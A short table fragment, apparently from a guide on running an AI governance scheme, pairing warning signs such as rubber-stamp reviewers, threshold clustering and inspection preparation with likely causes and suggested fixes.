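| Paperwork grows but incidents stay the same | The scheme rewards documents | Check random records against logs, and attach penalties to conduct |
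| Reported incidents jump soon after the start | Monitoring has improved | Run the new detectors over old logs before drawing conclusions |
| Developers leave the scheme | Mistaken sanctions are too common, or benefits too small | Require better evidence before a sanction, and add benefits that don't depend on how many others join |
| Reviewers never fail anyone | Reviewers depend on developers for fees or access, or everyone complies | Have an independent team repeat a random sample of reviews; if it finds failures, assign reviewers and pay them from a common fund |
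| Models cluster just below a threshold | A small change avoids every duty | Phase duties in gradually, or add a second criterion |
| Breaches appear only in unannounced checks | Developers prepare for inspections | Keep more inspection dates secret |
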